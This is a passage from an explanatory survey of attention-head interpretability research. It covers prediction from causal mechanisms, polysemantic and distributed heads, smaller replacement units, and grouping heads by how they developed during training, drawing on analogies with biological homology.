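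This method is harder to apply to a single large model. Li and colleagues could work out what their head classes predicted because they had hundreds of small models and knew which rules to look for. Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a frontier model, and two rules rarely explain its behavior on open-ended text. Li and colleagues acknowledge both problems and also expect individual heads to matter less in larger models.

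A correlation across models also doesn't show what to change in one of them. Suppose a model has a sign-matching head on the test strings and rejects only 70 percent of them. The ablation results suggest weakening the head, but an engineer might try to strengthen it because models with such heads tend to follow the nesting rule. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also regards prediction as the strongest test of an interpretation, but it requires the interpretation to specify what would happen under counterfactual conditions, so that people can act on it. The sign-matching class doesn't meet that requirement without the ablation.

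In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed which rule the models learned, and they did so without classifying heads. They estimated how each training string affected the complexity of the counting and nesting solutions, on the theory that training favors the simpler of two solutions that fit equally well. They then added strings that both rules reject. One kind was properly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. All 100 models trained with these strings learned to count, and the average share of test strings rejected fell from 31 percent to 0.4 percent. Adding strings with almost equal counts raised that share to 50 percent. These strings mainly made the nesting solution simpler, although Wang and Murfet had expected them to make the counting solution more complex.

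### Causal features as predictors

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that causal features are good predictors, which weakens the instrumentalist case for attention patterns. They tried to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers would be right after they changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as adding typos or translating the names.

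Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a mechanism that earlier research identified. For example, when the model outputs the country a city is in, part of its internal state encodes that country.

1. Find the directions in the residual stream that carry the country, by checking that swapping their content between two prompts also swaps the answers.
2. Run the model on a new prompt and save that content.
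3. Insert the content into runs on several other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
4. Count how often the model now gives the same country as it gave for the new prompt.

If it does so in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer in some other way, and so is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize right answers from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt. The table gives results for one altered version of each of their five tasks. Each score is how often a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one.

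| Task and change | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the name that isn't repeated; names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range? Different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country; different examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice; misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter; reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

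Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and beat earlier methods by 13.84 percent on average. It was most useful where researchers already understood the mechanism. For multiple-choice questions, they knew little beyond the fact that the model tracks the position of the chosen option, and the method's advantage over confidence was small.

A strong causal effect didn't guarantee a good prediction, either. Some features in early layers controlled the answer when the researchers swapped them, but predicted poorly whether the answer was right. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether its final answer is right or wrong, and makes its mistakes later.

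The study doesn't show that causal classes of heads predict better than pattern-based ones, because its features are directions in the residual stream and none of the methods it compared used classes of attention heads. It also predicted which of one model's answers would be right, whereas Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned. Katzy and colleagues' clusters of attention patterns are more comparable to the study's features, since they also predicted whether a model's answers were right, though often only weakly.

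#### Predictions across models and within them

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, made both kinds of prediction. They gave 13 language models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87 percent for problems like "44 + 22" but 36 percent in English words and 7 percent in Italian. In each model, the researchers found the 1 percent of MLP units with the largest estimated effect on the answers to the digit problems, and did the same for the word problems.

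Models whose digit and English circuits overlapped more were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75). Within a model, the problems that barely engaged the digit circuit were almost always ones the model got wrong. The model got some of the problems that did engage it right and others wrong, so the circuit predicted failure better than success. Direct patching of the circuits confirmed that the circuit usually had more effect on the problems the model got right.

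A simpler measure often predicted correctness as well as the circuit did. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 11.9 percent of the variation in whether English answers were right, compared with 11.0 percent for the circuit. In Spanish the figures were 20.4 and 5.3 percent. The circuit still added information that the uncertainty measure lacked. But something easier to obtain can predict better than causal features, just as training settings could predict better than Li and colleagues' heads.

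The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test. Entrants must predict whether a large reasoning model that solves an olympiad problem will also solve altered versions of it. On a sample, a probe was right 58 percent of the time and a classifier that used the model's confidence 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Neither baseline uses attention patterns or known causal mechanisms, so entrants could try both.

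#### Using both kinds of evidence

Attention patterns may be most useful for prediction once researchers know that a head matters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model counts characters to decide where a line of text should break. After identifying the heads that matter for counting, the researchers looked at what else those heads respond to and inserted tokens that would draw their attention away. The more an insertion did so, the more it tended to change the model's prediction of a line break. The attention patterns helped show which new inputs would mislead the model, but the researchers needed to know the heads' causal role to choose which ones to watch.

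## Is a whole head the right thing to classify?

A whole head is often the wrong thing to classify, because a head may do several unrelated things or share one operation with other heads. Classifying by attention pattern or by causal role usually gives each head a single label, which hides these possibilities. The alternative units researchers have found so far tend to split a simple operation, such as copying, into hundreds of pieces.

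### Heads that do several things

In 2023, researchers examined one head in a four-layer transformer with no MLPs. They collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention patterns from 5,000 pieces of web text and code, and sorted the rows by where the head attended. They labeled a row only if one behavior accounted for at least 95 percent of it. Most often the head attended to the last few tokens, but it sometimes acted as an induction head. In code, it often attended from an indented new line to an earlier line with a deeper indent. Many rows fit none of the labels.

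The researchers then wrote prompts that depended on each behavior. At the token where the behavior mattered, they forced the head to attend only to the start of the text.

| Behavior | Correct answers normally | Correct answers with attention redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Recent tokens | 100% | 80% |

The model relied on all three behaviors, so any single label for this head would leave out something important. Researchers call such heads polysemantic.

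Heads that do more than one thing may be the norm. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each of a layer's outputs from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, a researcher inspected the ten features most strongly associated with it. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two things. The paper confirmed this for head 10.2, which copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it harmed both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer.

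Luger and colleagues found a particularly clear case in Claude 3.5 Haiku with their tool HeadVis. Prior research had studied an early head that helps work out the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. The same head links the two tokens of years such as 1776, as described above, and on ordinary text it also links the parts of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

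To test whether these behaviors also differ inside the head, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three behaviors formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers treat this as a first check, because vectors can differ a lot in ways that don't affect where the head attends.

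### Why a neuron can't do the same

A head can keep several jobs apart by writing in different directions. A neuron always writes in the same direction, and only the strength varies:

$$\text{neuron output} = a(x)\,w$$

Suppose a neuron responds with strength 3 both to Korean text and to academic citations. It writes $3w$ in both cases, so a later component can't distinguish them from this neuron's output alone. The model needs other neurons to distinguish them, such as one that responds to Korean but not to citations. When features share neurons in this way, researchers say they are in superposition.

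A head's output can vary along up to 64 independent directions in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppose a head writes $3u$ for a split year and $3v$ for a line break, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. A later component that projects this output onto $u$ gets 3 for the year and 0 for the line break, without using any other head's output.

Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic with or without superposition, and they don't know which applies to the line-width head. Without superposition, we could give the head three labels, or replace it with three simpler heads that together produce the same output. They suggest trying this replacement, which would be a more direct test than looking for clusters. If superposition is involved, even a complete list of one head's jobs could leave out operations that only several heads together perform.

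### One general job or several narrow ones?

It can also be hard to count a head's jobs. Kamath and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multiple-choice questions. A feature marks the correct option, and a few heads find that feature and copy the option's letter to the answer. The researchers warned that their labels described only what the heads did on the prompt under study.

Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on ordinary text and found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that activated it most. The head also took part in judging the sentiment of a text and in following a dialogue between two speakers. These tasks involved different features. For example, the feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question never occurred together with the feature for sentiment.

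Other evidence suggested the head was doing one thing. Its vectors formed a continuous cloud instead of separate clusters, and it always copied information stored at the token it attended to. Features that marked different kinds of relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights mapped them close together. When the researchers repeated this analysis for the years behavior of the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

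The answer-selection head may therefore have one general job, which is to find and copy whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues lean toward this view but aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test it.

This uncertainty also affects the 90 percent estimate for GPT-2 small. Someone who inspected the features of a head like this one would probably see unrelated topics and count several jobs. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) raises the same question about translation models. It reports that modifying a single head sometimes improved performance on several grammatical phenomena or in several languages. The paper calls such heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs have something in common across tasks.

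### When the tokens are misleading

A third head in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly attends between names of places and people, with no obvious rule. Luger and colleagues worked out part of what it does by testing it on sentences they wrote themselves. Given a list of European countries that also included Zambia, the head attended from "Europe" to "Zambia".

They then tested 185 sentences that listed five cities and said all were in one country, although one city was foreign. The country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four in 98 percent of the sentences, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

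This behavior comes from the head's query and key weights. In the residual stream, a country's vector has an average cosine similarity of 0.17 with the vectors of its own cities. After the weights transform the vectors, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. The head therefore attends less to the country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the city that doesn't belong to it. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

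The rule was hard to recognize in ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit, earlier on, and another head had copied information about Zambia from that name onto "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median attention to "a" was 0.27.

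The head was therefore responding to a mismatch between two countries, although the model represented one of them at a word unrelated to countries. But the gap between 0.87 and 0.27 suggests that the mismatch only partly explains the strong attention in the original text. Many of the head's other examples didn't clearly fit the rule either, and Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does.

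This case is a problem for grouping heads by which words they attend to, because two heads that follow the same rule could have different attention patterns if earlier heads had moved the relevant information to different places. Grouping these heads by causal role would require more evidence. The existing evidence about all three comes from attention patterns, internal vectors and altered texts, not from removing the heads, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers depend on each behavior.

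### Operations that several heads share

Several heads might also each perform part of one operation. Unlike a backup head taking over, these heads would share the operation in the intact model. This is usually called attention superposition, but *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses that term only when the operations a layer spreads across heads outnumber those heads. It calls the more general case "distributed".

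*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) asked whether heads were the right unit to study. It noted that the researchers who proposed attention superposition in 2023 later decided that their first toy example didn't quite show it. A later toy model spread five operations over two heads, so attention superposition is possible in principle.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a distributed operation in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They broke the model's weight matrices into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and trained these pieces so that as few as possible were needed on any token. A piece of a query or key matrix can extend across all six heads in a layer.

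One head in the layer the researchers examined looked like a standard previous-token head, with about 60 percent of its attention on the token before. But several other heads also favored recent tokens. They traced this pattern to one query piece and one key piece, whose interaction was strongest at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended strongly to them, while ablating other query pieces made no visible difference.

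The query piece matters on 96.7 percent of tokens and also helps the heads attend to earlier punctuation, so ablating it could affect more than one behavior. The researchers therefore also removed only its interaction with the key piece, and attention to recent tokens again disappeared. This is good evidence that several heads share a mechanism that determines where they attend. But the heads seem to read mostly different information from those tokens, so they aren't duplicates.

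Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for operations shared across heads in an 18-layer model. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in which each feature could use a mixture of the heads' attention patterns, and compared it with a version that tied each feature to one head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and its features more often attended between seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues considered this significant evidence of attention superposition. But the version with mixed patterns is more flexible, so it might fit better even if the original model doesn't spread its operations across heads.

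Some of the same researchers were more cautious when they wrote about HeadVis. Luger and colleagues suspected that some operations are spread over several heads, but knew of no confirmed case in a real large language model. They wanted an example that becomes clear only when several heads are viewed together. The heads that count characters for line breaks don't qualify, because each makes sense by itself. By this standard, the previous-token behavior in the small model probably doesn't either, since one of its heads was easy to recognize alone.

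### Smaller units

Researchers have tried several ways to replace heads with smaller units. One is to train a sparse autoencoder on the attention outputs of all the heads in a layer together, so one feature can include contributions from several heads. This method doesn't explain why the heads attended where they did.

These features can still reveal something that labels for whole heads miss. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-2 small uses the position of the repeated name to complete the Mary-and-John sentences, but they had not found what "position" meant. Features from the layers with induction heads suggested that the model tracks whether the repeated name came before or after "and". *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* tested this by patching in those layers' outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and extra words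 but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", patching preserved 93 percent of the logit difference, measured against zero ablation. When the only change was from "and" to "alongside", it preserved 43 percent.

The multi-token transcoder that Jermyn and colleagues used as a substitute layer also shows where each feature comes from and where it goes. Each feature starts at one token, and a fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns carries it to later tokens. The method takes those patterns as given, so it doesn't explain them.

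Low-rank sparse attention learns new attention patterns as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 32 heads in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with about 32,000 units, of which at most 128 are active at a time. Each unit writes in one direction, and groups of 128 share a QK circuit. For the sum "36 + 62", three units identify the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to final digits from 4 to 6, and the third to final digits from 6 to 8, so only 36 fits all three.

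The method also found units that act as induction, name-mover and copy-suppression heads. In Pythia-160M, about half of the units came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more, although the paper elsewhere says only about 25 percent were spread over several heads. One unit that copies "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads. Each of those heads is recognizable on its own, so this example shows that heads can share an operation, but not that examining them individually would miss it.

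Other researchers split heads into directions using singular value decomposition of their weights. In name-mover head 9.6 of GPT-2 small, *Beyond Components* (2025) found directions for distinguishing people from actions, picking out important names and responding to the start of a text. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) also reports that such directions can correspond to features.

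### Why copying breaks into pieces

The main weakness of these small units is that many of them write in only one direction. Copying requires many directions, because "board" and "you" have different vectors. A head's OV circuit is a sum of simple pieces,

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_k v_k^{\top}$$

where each piece measures the input along $v_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. A head that copies many words needs many such pieces, even if a person would describe it as doing one thing.

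The autoencoders on attention outputs found hundreds of separate features for copying particular tokens. One responded when "board" was likely to come next because it had followed the current token earlier. He et al. found separate induction units for "you", "ve" (as in "I've") and last names. Luger et al. identify the same problem in all three replacement methods, and also for succession, which turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". They expect a better method to split the line-width head into three units but keep the answer-selection head as one complex unit.

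The pieces of a head aren't unique either. If a head perfectly copies everything in a two-dimensional space, any two perpendicular directions in that space describe it equally well. Sparse methods produce directions that are rarely active together, often with one piece per word. So how many properties two heads share depends on which descriptions we treat as basic, as in Watanabe's theorem.

Bushnaq and colleagues say that their method avoids "feature splitting", by which they mean only that the number of pieces in use doesn't depend on how many the method has room for. When they made room for eight times as many pieces, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of features in the MLP transcoders they compared grew almost in proportion to the room available. This is an advantage, but each piece still writes in one direction, so an operation like copying may still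 need many pieces. The researchers have a way to combine pieces into larger units, but they rarely used it.

It's also unclear where combining should stop. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped their features by which heads carried them, the groups varied smoothly in size, with no gap between small and large ones. They had expected that there might be many small groups for narrow operations and a few large ones for operations like copying.

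### Grouping the smaller units

Both kinds of grouping could apply to these units, but they would compare and test different things.

| Unit | What pattern-based grouping could compare | What causal grouping could test |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder feature | which earlier tokens contribute to it | removing it from the layer's output |
| Multi-token transcoder feature | its mixture of the heads' patterns | removing it from the substitute layer |
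| Low-rank sparse attention unit | its attention pattern | removing or patching the unit |
| Pair of query and key pieces | how much it raises attention at each distance | removing the pair's interaction |

Grouping features by attention pattern might bring the separate copying features together. Jermyn and colleagues found that many induction features had nearly identical mixtures of attention patterns, so this method would put "board" and "you" in one group. It would separate the line-width head's three behaviors only if their patterns differed enough. It would not separate units in low-rank sparse attention that share a QK circuit, because their attention patterns are identical by design. Researchers would need to compare what those units write, which is easier than for a whole head because each unit writes in only one direction.

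With causal grouping, the result would again depend on the task. A test that measured only how well the model repeats "you" might find one important copying unit. In a test of copying in general, the effect would be spread over hundreds of units, so each might look unimportant. Causal grouping would also require testing far more units. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, while its replacement has about a million units, although most are inactive.

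Removing a unit from a substitute layer shows what that unit does in the substitute, which only approximates the original. In one test by He and colleagues, low-rank sparse attention left about 11 percent of the variation in the original layer's output unexplained. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found come from the model's own weights, but the ones that seemed necessary for each token also only approximated the original model. When the researchers removed or randomly weakened the rest, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 27 percent of its training.

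Luger and colleagues suggest trying the existing methods on a few early heads that people already understand. The line-width head would be a good test, because a researcher could check whether the resulting units separate years, words and line breaks without splitting each into many pieces.

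## Can heads be grouped by how they developed?

Researchers can group heads by how they developed during training, and in one small model the groups largely matched familiar kinds of head. This is still a grouping by similarity, but it compares the heads' training histories instead of their current attention patterns. It doesn't produce a family tree of kinds, because the heads in a model don't descend from a common ancestor.

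### Causal role is not ancestry

Pattern-based grouping resembles phenetics. Cladistics groups organisms by descent, regardless of what their parts do, so it places crocodiles with birds. Causal grouping is not the counterpart of cladistics, because it sorts heads by what they do.

Causal grouping is more like sorting animals by whether they fly with their forelimbs, which puts bats with birds. Bats are more closely related to whales, and they evolved flight separately from birds. Biologists therefore call bat and bird wings analogous, meaning that they have a similar function but did not inherit it from a common ancestor. As forelimbs, however, the wings are homologous, because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor.

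In *Function Without Purpose*, Amundson and Lauder (1994) argue that anatomists routinely use "function" in Cummins's sense, to mean a part's causal role. An anatomist can explain how a fish's jaw crushes snails by working out what each muscle contributes, without asking why the muscle evolved. But anatomists don't use causal roles to decide which muscle or bone they are looking at. The name "kneecap" describes what a bone does, but anatomists also recognize that bone, the patella, in species where it is too small to cap the knee. The philosopher Paul Griffiths makes the same point about the carpals, or wrist bones, which anatomists identify by their origin in an ancestral limb.

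The difference matters when a part stops working. A heart too malformed to pump can't perform its causal role, but an anatomist can still recognize it from its tissue. The philosopher Karen Neander argued that only function can define a category such as "heart". Amundson and Lauder accept that "heart" is a functional category when it covers both mollusks and vertebrates, but they point out that vertebrate hearts also have a distinctive structure. Causal grouping offers no structural way to identify a head that has stopped affecting the answer.

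Before Darwin, anatomists identified homologies by similar structure, similar connections to neighboring parts and a common origin in the embryo. Researchers could similarly compare heads by their weights, their connections to other heads and how they formed during training. In anatomy, these similarities turned out to be evidence of common descent, which heads in separately trained models do not share.

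### What could stand in for ancestry?

Descent means different things depending on which heads we compare.

| Heads compared | Descent | Family tree |
|---|---|---|
| Different heads in one model | none, since each starts from its own random weights | none |
| One head at successive points in training | a single line | none, because nothing branches |
| One head in a base model and its fine-tuned versions | yes, by copying | a tree of versions of that head |
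| Heads in separately trained models | none | none |

Fine-tuning is the closest parallel to biological descent. It starts from a copy of the base model, so each head begins as an exact copy of the base model's head in the same position. This explains why retrieval heads mostly keep their positions after fine-tuning. If someone fine-tunes the new model again, the next model also inherits any changes from the first round, much as species inherit derived characters.

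But we can't use this tree to identify kinds of head, because it connects only versions of the same head, never an induction head to a previous-token head. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 small would give 144 separate trees, one for each head, all with the same branches.

When similar heads appear in separately trained models, convergent evolution is the better comparison. Olah (2021) suggests this comparison for features and circuits that form repeatedly in different networks, in a set of rough notes titled *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*. His biological example is echolocation, which dolphins and bats evolved independently. By this comparison, "induction head" is a category like "wing", which includes structures that evolved separately in birds and bats.

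Olah also considers genome duplication, in which an organism gains a second copy of each gene and one copy can evolve a new function. He wonders whether this resembles the way one general feature in a small network sometimes corresponds to several specialized features in a larger one. He thinks the analogy is weak because training doesn't copy the feature. The same objection applies to heads, unless someone builds a larger model by duplicating the heads of a smaller one.

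A model's heads are separate from the start, unlike an embryo's cells, which all descend from one cell by division. But training can still resemble an embryo's development, in which similar cells branch into different tissues. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyzes a simplified attention model mathematically and finds a fast phase in which the heads don't specialize, followed by slower stages in which they do.

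### Recognizing a head in another model

A head's number within its layer is only a label. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of heads 1 and 4 doesn't change how the model behaves. When models start from different random weights, nothing in standard training makes head 4 in one correspond to head 4 in the other. The layer number is meaningful, however, because each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

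In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what else could justify saying that two models share a mechanism. Neuroscientists have a similar problem because no two brains are identical, and they compare cells by gene expression, connections, timing and function. Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" for models:

- **Functional:** the components meet the same functional definition. For example, removing them has similar effects on behavior.
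- **Developmental:** they form at similar points in training.
- **Positional:** they occupy similar layers, either by number or as a fraction of the model's depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in similar ways, as induction heads do with previous-token heads.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or structures in the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats a shared function as the minimum requirement and the other axes as further evidence, so two circuits that do the same thing seem more alike if they also formed at similar times. Induction heads do well by this standard because researchers have found similarities on the first four axes. In an essay about the paper, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott adds that he knows of no study of the fifth axis.

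Two components could match on all five of these axes without common descent if the same data and architecture produced the same solution twice.

### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on previous-token heads, which he calls 1-back heads. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, in nine versions of each size that started from different random seeds. He gave these 36 models sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and calculated each head's average attention to the previous token. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, the score is

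$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

Trott then tracked the highest score of any head in each model during training. Strong attention to the previous token typically appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all the models. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

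Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak. The peak rose by 0.07 for each unit increase in the logarithm of parameter count. Trajectories also matched more closely across model sizes among larger models.

The positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, which have six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across all sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers attended less to the previous token on average. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location isn't. Still, two neighboring layers out of six is a fairly narrow range, so position is still somewhat informative in the smallest models.

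The agreement on timing is good evidence that these models acquire previous-token attention at a predictable stage. But the correlations probably make the models look more alike than they are, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Most of the 16 checkpoints also come from the first 1,000 steps, so later differences could be missing. Trott tracked the highest score at each checkpoint, which could have come from different heads at different times, so the curve describes the model's development and may not describe that of any one head.

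Trott measured only attention, which he calls a "purely behavioral" test, and didn't check what the heads contribute to predictions. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looked in two Pythia models for heads that attend to a word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. Some heads attended to such words significantly more than their general attention to the previous token would explain. In the smaller model, one of these heads was also a candidate previous-token head. Its attention to previous tokens and its attention to disambiguating words changed at about the same time, around step 2,000, so the timing alone wouldn't show which job, if either, defines the head.

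Trott hopes that researchers will eventually have a "phylogeny" of models that they can use to predict which models share which mechanisms. He expects these predictions to be based on design properties such as size and training data, so the term would apply only loosely.

### Grouping heads by their training curves

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) grouped heads by how they developed throughout training. Their model had two layers with eight heads each, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters, and they trained it for about 50,000 steps.

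The refined local learning coefficient measures how precisely a head's weights must be set to keep the model's performance. Suppose we hold the rest of the model fixed and let $V(t)$ be the volume of nearby settings of one head's weights that keep the loss within $t$ of its current value. The coefficient is

$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0}\, \log_2 \frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

If the loss rises with the square of a single weight $w$, then $V(t)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{t}$ and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss rises with $w^4$, the bottom of the curve is flatter and $\lambda = 1/4$. A low coefficient means the head can vary in many ways with little increase in loss, and the researchers interpret it as a sign of a simple computation.

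Nobody can calculate these volumes for a real transformer, so the researchers estimated the coefficient by making small random changes to the head's weights and measuring the average rise in loss. The method assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely halfway through. The researchers trust the ranking of the estimates more than their exact values.

Repeating the measurement throughout training gives each head a curve. The researchers clustered each layer's curves separately and compared the clusters with head types identified in the finished model. They had based these types partly on attention and partly on which tokens became harder to predict when they ablated each head. Layer 0 had two previous-token heads, one current-token head (which attends to the token being processed) and five "multigram" heads, which help predict common phrases. Layer 1 had two induction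 heads and six multigram heads.

In layer 1, all four clustering algorithms separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. With more clusters, two heads that help close brackets or complete pairs such as "neither … nor" also split off. The clusters matched the head types less well in layer 0, where a two-cluster split grouped one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads. Early in training, that head had spread its attention over the spaces in a text before becoming an ordinary multigram head. Its curve seems to still reflect this earlier behavior, so grouping by history separated it from the heads it had come to resemble.

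The two induction heads could also be distinguished by how they developed. Their coefficients were nearly identical at the end of training, but one head had formed several thousand steps after the other. The later head was more important for predicting computer code.

Mostly the same clusters appeared in three more models trained from other seeds. In one, a previous-token head fell in the same cluster as the current-token head, and in another the current-token head didn't stand out. The evidence is limited because there were only eight curves per layer and the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye.

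#### Do the groups match patterns or causal roles?

We can't tell from the study whether training curves match attention patterns better than causal roles, because the head types depend on both. The coefficient also overlaps with causal tests, since it measures how disturbing a head's weights changes the loss, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues say it can be seen as a kind of ablation. At the end of training, the coefficient and resampling ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order. But one induction head stood out more clearly in the coefficient's curves than in the ablation curves.

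Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Structural Inference* by estimating how each head in the same kind of model responds to a small shift in the training data, for example toward code or legal text. These responses again separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. Token by token, they correlated very little with the change in loss from ablating the head, so this grouping doesn't simply reproduce what ablation measures. But the separation rests on small differences, since a single shared direction accounted for 99.14 percent of the variation in the heads' responses in layer 1.

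*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same responses to map tokens instead of heads. It gives each token in a text a list of numbers, one for each component's response, and follows the map through training. Similar kinds of token, such as those in repeated sequences, tended to occupy the same parts of the map in all four seeds. Renumbering the heads doesn't change the distances between tokens, so researchers can compare models this way without matching their heads.

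### Heads with a shared past and different roles

A head is easy to track within a single training run because it stays in the same position in the model while its weights change. But its role may not stay the same. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that heads in OLMo-7B, a language model with public checkpoints, frequently went from inactive to specialized and back.

Grouping heads by their early role can put very different heads together. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* followed heads that had an induction pattern early in training and later lost it. In Pythia 1B, three of these heads came to attend mostly to the first token. Removing them when they first formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model made no meaningful difference.

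In another model, OLMoE, one former induction head came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it from the finished model still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large share of the 4 to 5 percent that the model scored on this test by then. Removing another head in the same model, which had attended to earlier copies throughout training and had never shown an induction pattern, did about as much damage. The heads' final attention patterns were thus a better guide to their effects than their early patterns. However, only one model had former induction heads of this kind, and each model was trained only once.

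Grouping heads by how they developed would put function-vector heads that began as induction heads in the same group as induction heads, even though the two now do different things. The forelimbs of bats, moles and whales are similarly related, since they share an origin but are now used for flying, digging and swimming.

The history researchers find for a head also depends on what they measure. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) selected heads in finished models and traced them back through training. It measured how much each head attended to the second mention in a text and how strongly its output pushed along a chosen direction. The sign of the second measurement shows whether the head pushes along that direction or against it.

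| Model and training step | Attention | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, step 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 160M, step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 160M, finished | 0.934 | −6.220 |
| 410M, step 3,000 | 0.722 | −0.246 |
| 410M, finished | 0.336 | −2.105 |

By step 3,000, the head in the smaller model had reached 91 percent of its final attention but only 22 percent of its final output. In the larger model, the head's attention later fell by more than half while its output grew more than eightfold. Someone who grouped these heads by their attention curves would conclude that one matured early and the other declined, even though both heads' outputs became much stronger.
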